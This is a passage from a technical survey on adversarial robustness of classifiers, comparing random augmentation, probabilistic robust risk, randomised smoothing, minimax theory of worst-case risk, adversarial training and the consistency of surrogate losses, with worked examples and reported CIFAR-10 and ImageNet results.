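A threshold t strictly between −0.2 and 0.2 mislabels a fraction (0.2 − t)/2.4 of the uniformly perturbed copies of −1 and (t + 0.2)/2.4 of those of +1. These fractions add up to 1/6 for every such t, and each input has probability 1/2, so the augmented risk is 1/12. But an attacker can push both inputs across the threshold, so the worst-case risk is 1. A classifier that always predicts + has a risk of 1/2 on both measures. This constant classifier is robust-optimal, but its augmented risk is six times that of the threshold.

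Uniform copies also leave a tie, because the end point t = 0.2 has the same augmented risk and a worst-case risk of only 1/2. Suppose instead that the density of the copies falls in a straight line from its peak at the original to zero at distance 1.2. This distribution still covers the whole perturbation set, but now t = 0 is the best threshold:

| Classifier | Augmented risk, uniform copies | Augmented risk, copies concentrated near the original | Worst-case risk |
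|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1/12 | 1/72 | 1 |
| t = 0.2 | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1/2 |
| Always + | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the concentrated copies, more data brings the learner closer to t = 0, the worst choice under attack. For uniform copies, the ratio bound is exact here. Each input has 1/12 of its copies on the wrong side at t = 0, so the ratio is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1.

Uniform copies can also succeed despite an overlap. If class + makes up 60% of the data, copies of + outnumber copies of − throughout the overlap, so the minimiser predicts + there and achieves the lowest possible worst-case risk, 0.4. Whether random augmentation works therefore depends on where the copies fall inside the perturbation set, and searching for a least favourable distribution is a way to find a better placement.

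### Ignoring a fraction of the perturbations

Several objectives lie between the average and the maximum. Robey and colleagues count an example as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of its copies:

probabilistic robust risk of f = P over (x, y) of [ P over x′ ~ A(x′ | x) of (f(x′) ≠ y) > ρ ]

At ρ = 0, the probabilistic robust risk ignores only errors of probability zero. In the two-point example with ε = 1.2 and uniform copies, the threshold t = 0 has zero probabilistic robust risk when ρ is at least 1/12. For smaller ρ, no classifier can keep the error probability at or below ρ for both inputs, so the lowest possible probabilistic robust risk rises to 1/2, the same as the lowest worst-case risk.

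The sharp cut-off at ρ makes the objective as hard to minimise as the 0-1 loss. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance, which here is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of the copies. Their algorithm draws a batch of copies of each example and adjusts a threshold until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it. It then updates the model to reduce the amount by which they exceed it. When ρ = 1, the conditional value at risk is the average loss over all the copies, so the objective is again the augmented risk.

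For the 0-1 loss, Bungert and colleagues show that the conditional value at risk equals

min(share of mislabelled copies / ρ, 1)

This function replaces the cut-off with a ramp that rises linearly and then stays at 1. It also connects the method to the ratio bound, because if every candidate that errs anywhere in B(x) errs on at least a fraction c of the copies, setting ρ = c makes the ramp equal the worst-case loss.

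Robey and colleagues also claim that their objective can need far less data than the worst-case risk. For any ρ₀ below 1/2, they construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/ρ₀), while a constant number is enough for their objective at any ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. They built the family to show that this saving is possible, so the result doesn't establish that it is typical.

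A proper learner must return a classifier from the given family. Under ordinary risk, a proper learner can succeed whenever the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Raman and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not extend to the probabilistic robust risk. For every ρ below 1, including ρ = 0, they find a family of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under that risk, even when the perturbed copies are drawn uniformly from ordinary balls.

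The construction starts with m inputs whose balls do not overlap. All the classifiers in the family err on the same region of each ball, and that region holds exactly a fraction ρ of the copies. Each classifier also errs on a tiny extra region in some of the balls, which pushes its error there above the limit of ρ. The extra regions of different classifiers never overlap, so the family is very simple as a set of labellings. But for every subset of the m inputs, some classifier fails on exactly that subset, so a learner that has seen only some of the inputs cannot tell which classifier is safe on the rest.

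Replacing the cut-off with the ramp removes the difficulty. Minimising the average loss on the sample then works for every family of finite VC dimension, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ρ². The algorithm of Robey and colleagues therefore approximates a quantity that is learnable even where the algorithm's original target is not. Another option is to keep the cut-off and train at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. Raman and colleagues prove that the learned classifier's risk at level ρ then approaches or beats the best achievable risk at level ρ*, though this takes more data the closer the two levels are.

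### A correction to the definition

Bungert and colleagues point out a flaw in the probabilistic robust risk. The risk counts only errors on the copies, so a classifier can mislabel the original input x without increasing the risk if it labels nearly all of the copies correctly. Their corrected version counts an example as an error if the classifier mislabels x itself or more than a fraction ρ of its copies. The corrected risk equals the ordinary risk plus a penalty for correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the boundary.

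They prove that, if the ramp replaces the cut-off and coverage is suitable, the lowest value of either version tends to the lowest worst-case risk as ρ tends to zero. But the classifiers that minimize either version need not become robust-optimal. In a numerical version of their counterexample, the attacker can move an input by any distance less than 1. Class − has inputs at 0 and 0.9, with probabilities 2/5 and 1/5, and class + has one at 2.5 with probability 2/5. The attacker can move 0.9 and 2.5 to the same point, so every classifier has a worst-case risk of at least 1/5.

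Consider a classifier that predicts + between 1.5 and 3.5 and also at the single point 0.9. In the limit ρ → 0, its corrected risk is 1/5, the lowest possible, because a random copy of 0 lands on 0.9 with probability zero. An attacker can always move 0 to 0.9, which raises the worst-case risk to 3/5. Including other real examples from B(x) among the copies of x gives a stronger form of coverage that fixes this problem. If the minimisers then converge as ρ → 0, their limit is robust-optimal after a change on a set of probability zero.

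In experiments the correction made little difference. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with either version mislabeled some points while labeling most of their perturbed copies correctly. Small values of ρ did not bring worst-case robustness either. The limit suggests that accuracy under attack should rise as ρ shrinks, but the corrected method had 11.8% at ρ = 0.3 and only 0.15% at ρ = 0.01. Bungert and colleagues note that the algorithms have trouble computing the conditional value at risk when ρ is very small. With a limited number of copies, the worst 1% may be a single copy or none.

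### Rare perturbations and attackers

If the perturbations come from sensor noise, ρ is a failure rate, and a user may accept 1%. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If 1% of an input's perturbations are mislabelled, an attacker guessing at random has about a 50% chance of finding one within 69 attempts, and an attacker who can compute the model's gradients can use them to search instead of guessing.

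High dimension makes the probabilistic requirement weaker still. Robey and colleagues study linear classifiers for two classes with Gaussian inputs in dimension d. For any fixed ρ between 0 and 1/2, they prove that the gap between the lowest probabilistic robust risk and the Bayes risk shrinks like 1/√d, whereas at ρ = 0 it does not shrink. They present this as relief from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the gap vanishes because a random perturbation hardly moves the input toward the decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius ε, a linear classifier keeps its prediction under 99% of them once its boundary is about 0.04ε away, even though an attacker can cross that boundary using about 4% of the permitted distance.

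Neural networks show the same gap between random and chosen perturbations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods across 229 models. These are their results for one network on CIFAR-10, where the middle columns give the share of random perturbations that leave a correctly classified image correctly classified:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Random perturbations withstood, radius 0.03 | Random perturbations withstood, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack |
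|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.00% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.02% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.18% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives robustness to random perturbations for free, but that training on random perturbations does not give adversarial robustness. They suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Their claim about training on random perturbations is much better supported than their claim about adversarial training. The middle columns leave out images that the model misclassifies before any perturbation, which favours adversarial training because the adversarially trained model misclassifies more of them. If those images count as failures, the noise-trained model withstands at least 99% of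 perturbations of radius 0.03 on about 89% of all test images, against 82% for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained model does better whether or not those images are included. A user therefore has a reason to train on noise if they expect only small random noise, but not if they expect an attacker.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) deliberately move further from the worst case in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They draw harmful perturbations at random and give each a weight that falls exponentially with its loss, so the most harmful ones count least. They report that this consistently improves robustness to random perturbations. The weighting is poorly suited to defending against an attacker because it favours the less harmful perturbations.

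### Randomised smoothing

An average over noise can give a worst-case guarantee if the user also averages at test time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier f, usually one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate of x many times and returns the label that f gives most often. If f gives that label with probability p > 1/2, then g returns it for every input at a Euclidean distance from x of less than

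σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ.

The proof rests on the worst-case base classifier. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p around x, the one whose probability falls most when the input moves by δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, it still gives the label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of δ. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A move of length 1 leaves the label with a probability of at least about 63%, so g does not change its answer. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

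The result also gives a ratio bound. If an attacker within distance r can make g wrong, then f must mislabel at least a fraction Φ(−r/σ) of the noisy copies of x. Therefore

worst-case risk of g at radius r ≤ augmented risk of f / Φ(−r/σ)

At r = σ, the bound is about 6.3 times the augmented risk, whatever the dimension. It avoids the collapse of c because it applies to g, whose prediction depends on many points around the input. The classifier f may be as fragile as before. The noise is also typically much larger than the attacker's perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, while the certified radius at p = 0.99 is 1.16.

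The difficulty is finding an f that recognises such noisy images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at radius 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At radius 3 they certified 12%, and the ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. Training on noise greatly improves certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that an earlier smoothing method with Laplace noise certified 60.4% on CIFAR-10 with noise-augmented training and 12.8% without, at radius 0.5 measured by the sum of the absolute changes. Even here, adversarial training can improve on random copies alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that adding it to Gaussian smoothing produced larger certified radii.

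*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to the detection of network attacks and finds that robustness against actual attacks exceeded the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because only the certified accuracy counts inputs that the model mislabels without any attack. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so stronger ones might narrow the gap. The main practical drawbacks of smoothing are that g needs many noisy copies of every input and that the certificate holds only with high probability, since p is an estimate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a formula and makes certification nearly ten times faster.

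In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. An alternative now is to use a network whose scores provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate K as the input moves. With two classes and a score of s, such a network cannot change its answer within distance |s|/K. This guarantee is certain and needs no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier networks of this type, by up to 8% at radius 1.

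## Is there an augmentation distribution that turns ordinary training into worst-case training?

Training on randomly perturbed copies fails to protect against an attacker when too few of the copies raise the classifier's loss. A learner could instead move every training input to a point that does raise the loss, then train in the ordinary way. For two classes, a minimax theorem shows that the inputs can be moved so that the lowest ordinary risk on the moved data equals the lowest worst-case risk on the original problem. But a classifier that does well on the moved data need not be robust.

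### Attacks as rearrangements of the data

An attacker who moves each input by at most ε turns one data distribution into another. The ∞-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are in this sense. Imagine each distribution as a heap of sand, and consider every plan for carrying the first heap into the shape of the second. The distance is the longest journey of any grain, under the plan that keeps this longest journey as short as possible. In symbols,

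W∞(Q, Q′) = inf over γ of ess sup over (x, x′) ~ γ of |x − x′|

Here the plan γ is a coupling, a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows Q and x′ follows Q′, and "ess sup" is the essential supremum. If Q is uniform from 0 to 1 and Q′ is uniform from 0.3 to 1.3, the distance is 0.3.

The attacker cannot change labels, so the input distribution of each class shifts separately. A data distribution is called reachable if it has the same class proportions as the original and the input distribution of each class is within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the worst-case risk of any classifier equals its highest ordinary risk over the reachable distributions.

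Every reachable distribution Q therefore limits what a learner can achieve. Write "Bayes risk of Q" for the lowest ordinary risk on Q. Then for every classifier f,

worst-case risk of f ≥ ordinary risk of f on Q ≥ Bayes risk of Q

The minimax theorem says that the best of these lower bounds is exact:

min over f of worst-case risk of f = max over reachable Q of Bayes risk of Q

On the left, the learner picks a classifier and the attacker responds, while on the right, the attacker commits to a rearrangement and the learner responds. The theorem means that neither player gains by going second. For any two-class data distribution in d-dimensional space, with or without a density, Frank and Niles-Weed show that some classifier attains the minimum and some reachable distribution, called the least favourable distribution, attains the maximum. Pydi and Jog extend the equality to other spaces in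 which any two points have a midpoint, but there the theorem does not always guarantee that an optimal classifier exists.

For a finite data set, the theorem follows from a pairing argument. Two examples of opposite classes conflict if they lie at most 2ε apart, because an attacker can move both to the midpoint. If we form as many conflicting pairs as possible, using each example at most once, every classifier fails on at least one member of each pair, so it makes at least as many worst-case errors as there are pairs. The learner can protect any group of examples that contains no conflict, so it only has to give up the fewest examples whose removal leaves such a group. If conflicts occur only between two classes, this smallest number equals the largest number of pairs, by König's theorem in graph theory. The attacker can force that many errors by moving both members of each pair to their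 midpoint.

Pydi and Jog's formula for two equally common classes has the same form. The lowest worst-case risk is (1 − D)/2, where D is the smallest fraction of one class that can be left unpaired when its inputs are paired with inputs of the other class at most 2ε away.

### Training on the moved data

In some problems, ordinary training on the least favourable distribution yields the robust-optimal classifier. Suppose that class + makes up 60% of the data, that its inputs are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that the inputs of class − have the same distribution around −1. An attacker can move each input by at most ε = 0.5. The augmentation moves every + input left by 0.5 and every − input right by 0.5. The Bayes classifier for the moved data predicts + above −0.41. Because these moves are the strongest attack on that threshold, its worst-case risk equals the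 Bayes risk of the moved data, 0.2945, and no classifier has a lower worst-case risk. Ordinary training on the unmoved data would put the threshold at −0.20, where the worst-case risk is 0.2979. This augmentation depends on the label as well as the input.

In the two-point example with ε = 1.2, by contrast, the attacker can move both −1 and +1 to 0. This gives a Bayes risk of 1/2, which equals the lowest achievable worst-case risk. But any label at 0 is wrong for half of the moved data, so every classifier has the same risk on that data. The threshold t = 0 therefore minimises this risk even though its worst-case risk is 1. Another least favourable distribution would not help, because a Bayes risk of 1/2 requires the two classes to have identical distributions after the move.

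Even without ties, a Bayes classifier for the moved data can have a high worst-case risk. If class + makes up 60% of the two-point data and both classes are moved to 0, every Bayes classifier predicts + there and has a risk of 0.4 on the moved data. The threshold t = −0.1 is one of these classifiers, but like every threshold inside the overlap, it has a worst-case risk of 1. The moved data occupy a single point and don't constrain the classifier anywhere else. Spreading both classes uniformly from −0.2 to 0.2 also attains the maximum Bayes risk of 0.4, but it makes a better training set because the learner must then predict + almost everywhere in the overlap.

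An augmentation distribution can also give the wrong minimum risk but the right minimisers. With equal classes again, if the augmentation moves −1 to 0.2 and leaves +1 alone, every threshold from 0.2 up to, but not including, 1 has zero ordinary risk on the augmented data. Each of these thresholds is robust-optimal, but its worst-case risk is 1/2.

### Complementary slackness

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an exact test. A classifier f is robust-optimal and a reachable distribution Q is least favourable if and only if two conditions hold:

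- f is a Bayes classifier for Q.
- Q is a strongest attack on f, so that within each class the error of f on Q equals its worst-case error.

Conditions of this kind are called complementary slackness, a term from linear programming. They are sufficient because the second makes the worst-case risk of f equal to its risk on Q, and the first makes that risk equal to the Bayes risk of Q. Both inequalities in the chain above then become equalities, so no classifier has a lower worst-case risk than f and no distribution is more harmful than Q.

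In the two-point example with equal classes, the threshold t = 0 satisfies the first condition but fails the second. It labels 0 as −, so it classifies the moved copy of −1 correctly, but an attacker could cause an error by moving −1 to 0.2. The classifier that always predicts + satisfies both conditions, because it is wrong on all of class − and right on all of class + wherever the attacker moves the points.

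Frank and Niles-Weed also prove a version for sequences. If both conditions hold in the limit, the sequence is a minimising sequence for the worst-case risk. They use this to decide which training losses are consistent.

The least favourable distributions also show whether the robust-optimal classifier is unique. Frank calls two robust-optimal classifiers equivalent if every classifier that agrees with both of them wherever they agree is robust-optimal. For data with a density, the robust-optimal classifier is unique up to this equivalence exactly when some least favourable distribution has no region where the two classes are equally likely. In the one-dimensional examples of *A Notion of Uniqueness*, uniqueness often failed only at a few values of ε when one class was more common than the other.

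### Copies that depend on the current model

In the example with normal distributions, it was obvious which way to move each input. For images, the harmful direction depends on where the best boundary runs, so finding a least favourable distribution in advance may be as hard as finding the robust classifier. (The task is easier for a user who fears a changed correlation, because the ideal distribution is then often one in which the misleading clue and the label are unrelated.)

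Adversarial training instead chooses the copies to suit the current model. For a model f, let λ_f(x′ | x, y) be a distribution that puts all of its probability on the members of B(x) with the highest loss. Then

worst-case risk of f = E over (x, y) of E over x′ ~ λ_f(x′ | x, y) of loss(f(x′), y)

This equality requires no minimax theorem. It holds for any number of classes and any family of models, as long as the loss attains its maximum on each perturbation set. Under this condition, some augmentation distribution makes a given model's augmented risk equal its worst-case risk, but that distribution depends on the model.

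Adversarial training alternates between drawing copies from an approximation of λ_f and adjusting f to lower the loss on them. It usually finds the copies by projected gradient ascent, which starts at or near x and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss. If a step leaves B(x), the search moves to the nearest point in B(x). The search can get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is lower than in the true worst case.

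Training to completion on one model's worst copies can make the learner cycle between models. In the two-point example with ε = 1.2, suppose the learner can choose only between predicting + above 0 and − elsewhere, or the reverse. Against the first rule, the attacker moves −1 to 0.2 and +1 to −0.2. The reverse rule fits these copies perfectly, so the learner switches to it. The reverse rule is wrong on the original inputs, so the attacker leaves them unchanged, and the learner switches back. Each rule has a worst-case risk of 1. In practice, training updates the model slightly after each batch of copies, which makes the switches less abrupt but does not guarantee that they stop.

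### Sampling harmful perturbations

In a paper that predates their work on probabilistic robustness, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, replace the search for a single worst perturbation with sampling from a spread-out distribution. They derive its form:

λ(x′ | x, y) = max(loss(f(x′), y) − m, 0) / s

The cut-off m excludes perturbations with a low loss, and s makes the total probability 1. Both depend on x, y and the model. As s tends to zero, m rises to the maximum loss and the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations.

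Robey and colleagues present training on this distribution as equivalent to worst-case training. If the loss varies continuously over B(x), the two are exactly equivalent only in the limit as s tends to zero. For example, suppose that a perturbation is a number between 0 and 1 and that its loss equals that number. The highest loss is 1, and uniformly sampled copies have an average loss of 0.5. Sampling from this distribution instead raises the average to 0.67 when m = 0 and s = 0.5, and to 0.9 when m = 0.7 and s = 0.045.

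Their algorithm uses m = 0, so a perturbation's probability is proportional to its loss. They sample from this distribution with Langevin Monte Carlo. Each step moves the copy in a direction that raises the logarithm of the loss, adds random noise, and projects the result back into B(x). Without the noise, this would be projected gradient ascent. They also require the ordinary training loss to stay below a chosen limit. They raise the weight on this loss while it exceeds the limit and lower the weight otherwise.

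They report these results on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range and used 20 steps of gradient ascent:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, with projected gradient ascent | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| MART, the strongest earlier method under this attack | 78.9% | 49.8% |
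| Langevin sampling, ordinary loss limited to 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Langevin sampling, ordinary loss limited to 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Langevin sampling, fixed weight of 0.1 on the ordinary loss | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Robey and colleagues attribute their method's robustness to the adaptive weight. The last row weakens that explanation, since a fixed weight gave higher accuracy on unaltered images than either adaptive run and came within 0.6 points of one of them under attack. *A Notion of Uniqueness* cites a later method that reached 71% under attacks of the same size.

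The loss-proportional distribution probably does not explain the gains either. Its average loss equals the mean loss of uniform copies plus the variance of their losses divided by that mean. If uniform copies of an image have a mean loss of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, sampling in proportion to the loss raises the average only to 0.125, even if a rare perturbation has a loss of 5. In high dimensions, random perturbations of an image tend to have similar losses, so a sampler that reproduced this distribution accurately would return perturbations close to random noise. The short gradient ascent probably matters more than the distribution it is meant to approximate.

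Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, use the same loss-proportional distribution for transformations such as rotations, aiming for ordinary accuracy. They minimise the ordinary loss while keeping the average loss on the transformed copies below a limit. Their sampler, a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, picks a transformation uniformly at random, proposes another, and switches to the new one with probability min(1, new loss / old loss). It then repeats the proposal once. It needs no gradients, so it also works for non-differentiable transformations.

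Two proposals can be enough if harmful transformations are common. If half of the transformations are harmful, with a loss of 3, and the rest have a loss of 1, the target distribution picks a harmful one 75% of the time and the sampler does so 72% of the time. If only 1% are harmful but their loss is 100 times as high, the target distribution picks a harmful one 50% of the time, while the sampler does so only 3% of the time. An attacker would exploit the rare transformations that such a sampler misses.

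The approximation appears to do little harm to ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Hounie and colleagues reached 97.85% with a large network and a wide set of transformations, compared with 97.46% for TrivialAugment, which applies a random transformation to each image. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the figures were 84.89% and 84.33%. Their method did slightly worse on photographs of house numbers, with 98.01% compared with 98.11%. In a separate comparison on both CIFAR data sets, loss-proportional sampling gave lower test errors than uniform sampling under the same limits. Hounie and colleagues did not test the models against attackers. They cite evidence that transformations milder than the worst case can reduce the bias that augmentation introduces, so a sampler that falls short of the maximum may even be better for their purpose.

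### Restricted and randomised classifiers

The minimax theorem for two classes assumes that the learner can choose any measurable classifier. The equality fails if the learner can choose only between the two rules from the circular example. Both rules have a worst-case risk of 1. But if the attacker commits first, the learner can pick the rule that does better on the moved data. The two rules always give opposite answers, so one of them errs at most half of the time. The attacker can still force a risk of 1/2 by moving both inputs to 0, so the risk is 1 when the attacker moves second and 1/2 when the learner does.

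The learner can close the gap by tossing a fair coin for every input to choose between the two rules. The answer is then wrong with probability 1/2 wherever the attacker moves the input, so the worst-case risk is 1/2, the same as when the attacker commits first.

Randomisation works more generally because the error probability of a mixture of classifiers is the weighted average of their individual error probabilities. The expected risk is therefore linear in the mixture weights, as minimax theorems for convex problems require. According to Pydi and Jog, Meunier and colleagues proved in this way that the game has a mixed equilibrium, in which the learner randomises over a parametrised family of classifiers, such as neural networks with different parameters.

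With three classes, a gap can appear even if every deterministic classifier is available. Place three equally likely classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 2, and let ε = 1.1. The attacker can move any two corners to the midpoint between them, which is 1 away from each, but cannot bring all three together, because the centre of the triangle is 1.15 away from each corner. Since any two classes can be made to coincide, a deterministic classifier can protect only one class, and its worst-case risk is at least 2/3.

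An attacker who commits first does best by sending half of each class to each of its two nearest midpoints. Every midpoint then holds equal amounts of two classes, so the Bayes risk is 1/2. A randomised classifier can match this risk by guessing evenly between two classes wherever their perturbation sets overlap. The pairing argument fails here because the conflicts are no longer between just two groups.

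Kim and Kwon use randomised classifiers, which return a probability for each class, and define the loss as the probability of a wrong answer. In this model, a robust classifier and an optimal attack both exist for any number of classes. A learner can also approximate both from data if the attack penalty rises smoothly, as they assume, which excludes a hard limit of ε. As the sample grows, some subsequence of the optimal classifiers and attacks for the samples converges to an optimal pair for the true distribution. Computing the optimal attack for a large set of images remains a separate problem.

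Randomisation protects the learner only if the attacker has to act before the coin toss that chooses between the two rules. An attacker who can see which rule is in use defeats it every time, and the worst-case risk returns to 1. If the learner tosses the coin again for each query, an attacker who can retry succeeds within two attempts on average.

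## Does minimising the training loss also minimise the worst-case error?

Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst-case surrogate risk, which is the worst-case risk with a surrogate loss φ in place of the 0-1 loss:

worst-case surrogate risk of f = E over (x, y) of sup over x′ in B(x) of φ(y·f(x′))

For every convex loss, including the logistic loss, there are data distributions on which a learner can bring this risk arbitrarily close to its minimum while an attacker can still cause an error on every input.

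### Ties between the classes

Without an attacker, a learner can minimise the surrogate risk separately at each input. If x belongs to class + with probability η, the expected surrogate loss of a score α at x is ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α). For the logistic loss, the best score is log(η/(1 − η)), which is positive when η is above 1/2 and negative when η is below it. For the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), the best score is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Minimising either loss therefore gives the Bayes classifier, so both are consistent for the ordinary risk.

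At η = 1/2, a score of 0 minimises both losses. Without an attacker, it doesn't matter if the learned score is slightly above or below 0, because either label is wrong half of the time. But if the scores near x are tiny and have both signs, an attacker can always pick a copy with the wrong sign. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* to prove that no convex loss is consistent for the worst-case risk on every distribution.

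### The uniform-ball counterexample

Frank and Niles-Weed adapt the argument to data with a density. The two classes are equally common and both uniform on a ball of radius R around 0. The input therefore carries no information about the label, and every classifier has an ordinary risk of 1/2. The attacker's radius is ε = 2R, which is enough to move any input in the ball to any other. Let f_n(x) be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else.

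The attacker moves every input of class − to the centre, where f_n predicts +. Inputs of class + already have a negative score, except at the centre, and the attacker can move an input away from there. Every prediction is then wrong, so the worst-case risk of f_n is 1 for every n. A constant classifier has a worst-case risk of 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

The same moves give the highest surrogate loss. An example of class + with score −1/n has loss φ(−1/n), as does an example of class − with score 1/n. The worst-case surrogate risk of f_n is therefore φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows. If φ is convex, no function can have a worst-case surrogate risk below φ(0), because the worst-case surrogate risk is at least the ordinary surrogate risk, and a score α at any input has expected loss [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2, which is at least φ(0) by convexity. So f_n is a minimising sequence for the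 worst-case surrogate risk but not for the worst-case error. With the logistic loss and n = 100, the worst-case surrogate risk is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693.

In one dimension, the straight line f_n(x) = x/n also fails, because the attacker can move each + input left by 2R and each − input right by 2R, so the failure does not depend on the odd shape of the earlier f_n. It can also occur at any radius ε > 0, however small, because a learner could give the score 1/n to a grid of points so fine that every input has one within distance ε, and −1/n to everything else.

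This failure can also occur when the original labels have no noise. In the two-point example with ε = 1.2, let the score be 1/n above 0 and −1/n elsewhere. The attacker can push both inputs across 0, so the worst-case risk is 1, twice the lowest possible value. The surrogate risk is again φ(−1/n), which approaches its minimum, φ(0), as n grows. The minimum is φ(0) because the attacker can move both inputs to the same point, where the two labels are equally likely.

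Comparing exact minimisers would not reveal the problem. The function f = 0 minimises the surrogate risk on the ball and, under the usual convention that a score of 0 means −, is a constant classifier with the lowest possible worst-case risk. Frank and Niles-Weed's later example on the ball refutes a claim in their 2022 paper, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, that for data with a density, every loss consistent for the ordinary risk is also consistent for the worst-case risk. They had reached that conclusion by comparing minimisers.

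### The exact condition

Frank and Niles-Weed consider losses that are continuous, never negative and never increasing, and that tend to zero as the score grows. They prove that such a loss is consistent for the worst-case risk on every distribution exactly when

inf over α of [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2 < φ(0)

Minimising the training loss is guaranteed to minimise the worst-case error only if, when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score α gives a lower expected loss than a score of zero, that is, ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0). No convex loss φ meets this condition, because convexity makes the average on the left at least φ(0).

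The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)), is 1 for scores up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at α = ρ, and remains 0 for higher scores. At α = ρ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, while φ(0) = 1, so the condition holds. The shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) with τ > 0, also meets the condition, because the average tends to 1/2 for large α and the shift makes φ(0) greater than 1/2. Non-convexity is necessary but not sufficient, since the unshifted sigmoid is also non-convex but fails the condition because φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α.

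| Loss | φ(0) | Infimum of [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2 | Consistent on every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, no shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Meunier and colleagues had already proved that a family of losses including the shifted sigmoid is calibrated, a weaker property that concerns one input at a time. Calibration and consistency are equivalent for ordinary risk, but under attack calibration is necessary but need not be sufficient for consistency, because the best score at one input can depend on nearby inputs. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that their losses were also consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem confirms this.

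The consistent losses are harder to optimise. The ρ-margin loss is flat for all negative scores, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, but it is nearly flat for badly misclassified examples, where the logistic loss is steepest.

### Why it helps to keep scores away from zero

The proof uses the minimax theorem for surrogate losses. It starts with a rearrangement of the data, within the attacker's reach, that makes the lowest achievable surrogate risk as high as possible. If f_n is a minimising sequence for the worst-case surrogate risk, its surrogate risk on the moved data must approach the minimum for that data. The moves must also approach the strongest attack on f_n, meaning that the surrogate loss at the moved copy of x approaches the highest surrogate loss in B(x). If both statements also hold for the 0-1 loss, f_n is also a minimising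 sequence for the worst-case 0-1 risk.

The first statement carries over because the loss is consistent for the ordinary risk. The second fails for convex losses. On the uniform ball, leaving all the inputs in place is a least favourable rearrangement. An input of class − has a score of −1/n where it is, but the attacker could move it to the centre, where the score is 1/n. As n grows, the difference in surrogate loss between these two places tends to zero, but the difference in 0-1 loss remains 1.

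The exact condition rules this out. It implies that there are positive numbers c and δ such that any score between −c and c gives a surrogate loss at least δ higher than the best score does, whatever the value of η. As f_n approaches the minimum, the share of the moved data with scores in that band must tend to zero. Now suppose that the moved copy of a + input has a score above c, although the attacker could have found a score of 0 or less. Choosing that lower score would have raised the surrogate loss by at least φ(0) − φ(c), a fixed positive amount. Since the moves approach the strongest attack, this can happen only for a vanishing share of the inputs. So if the attacker can cause an error on an input, the classifier nearly always misclassifies the moved copy already.

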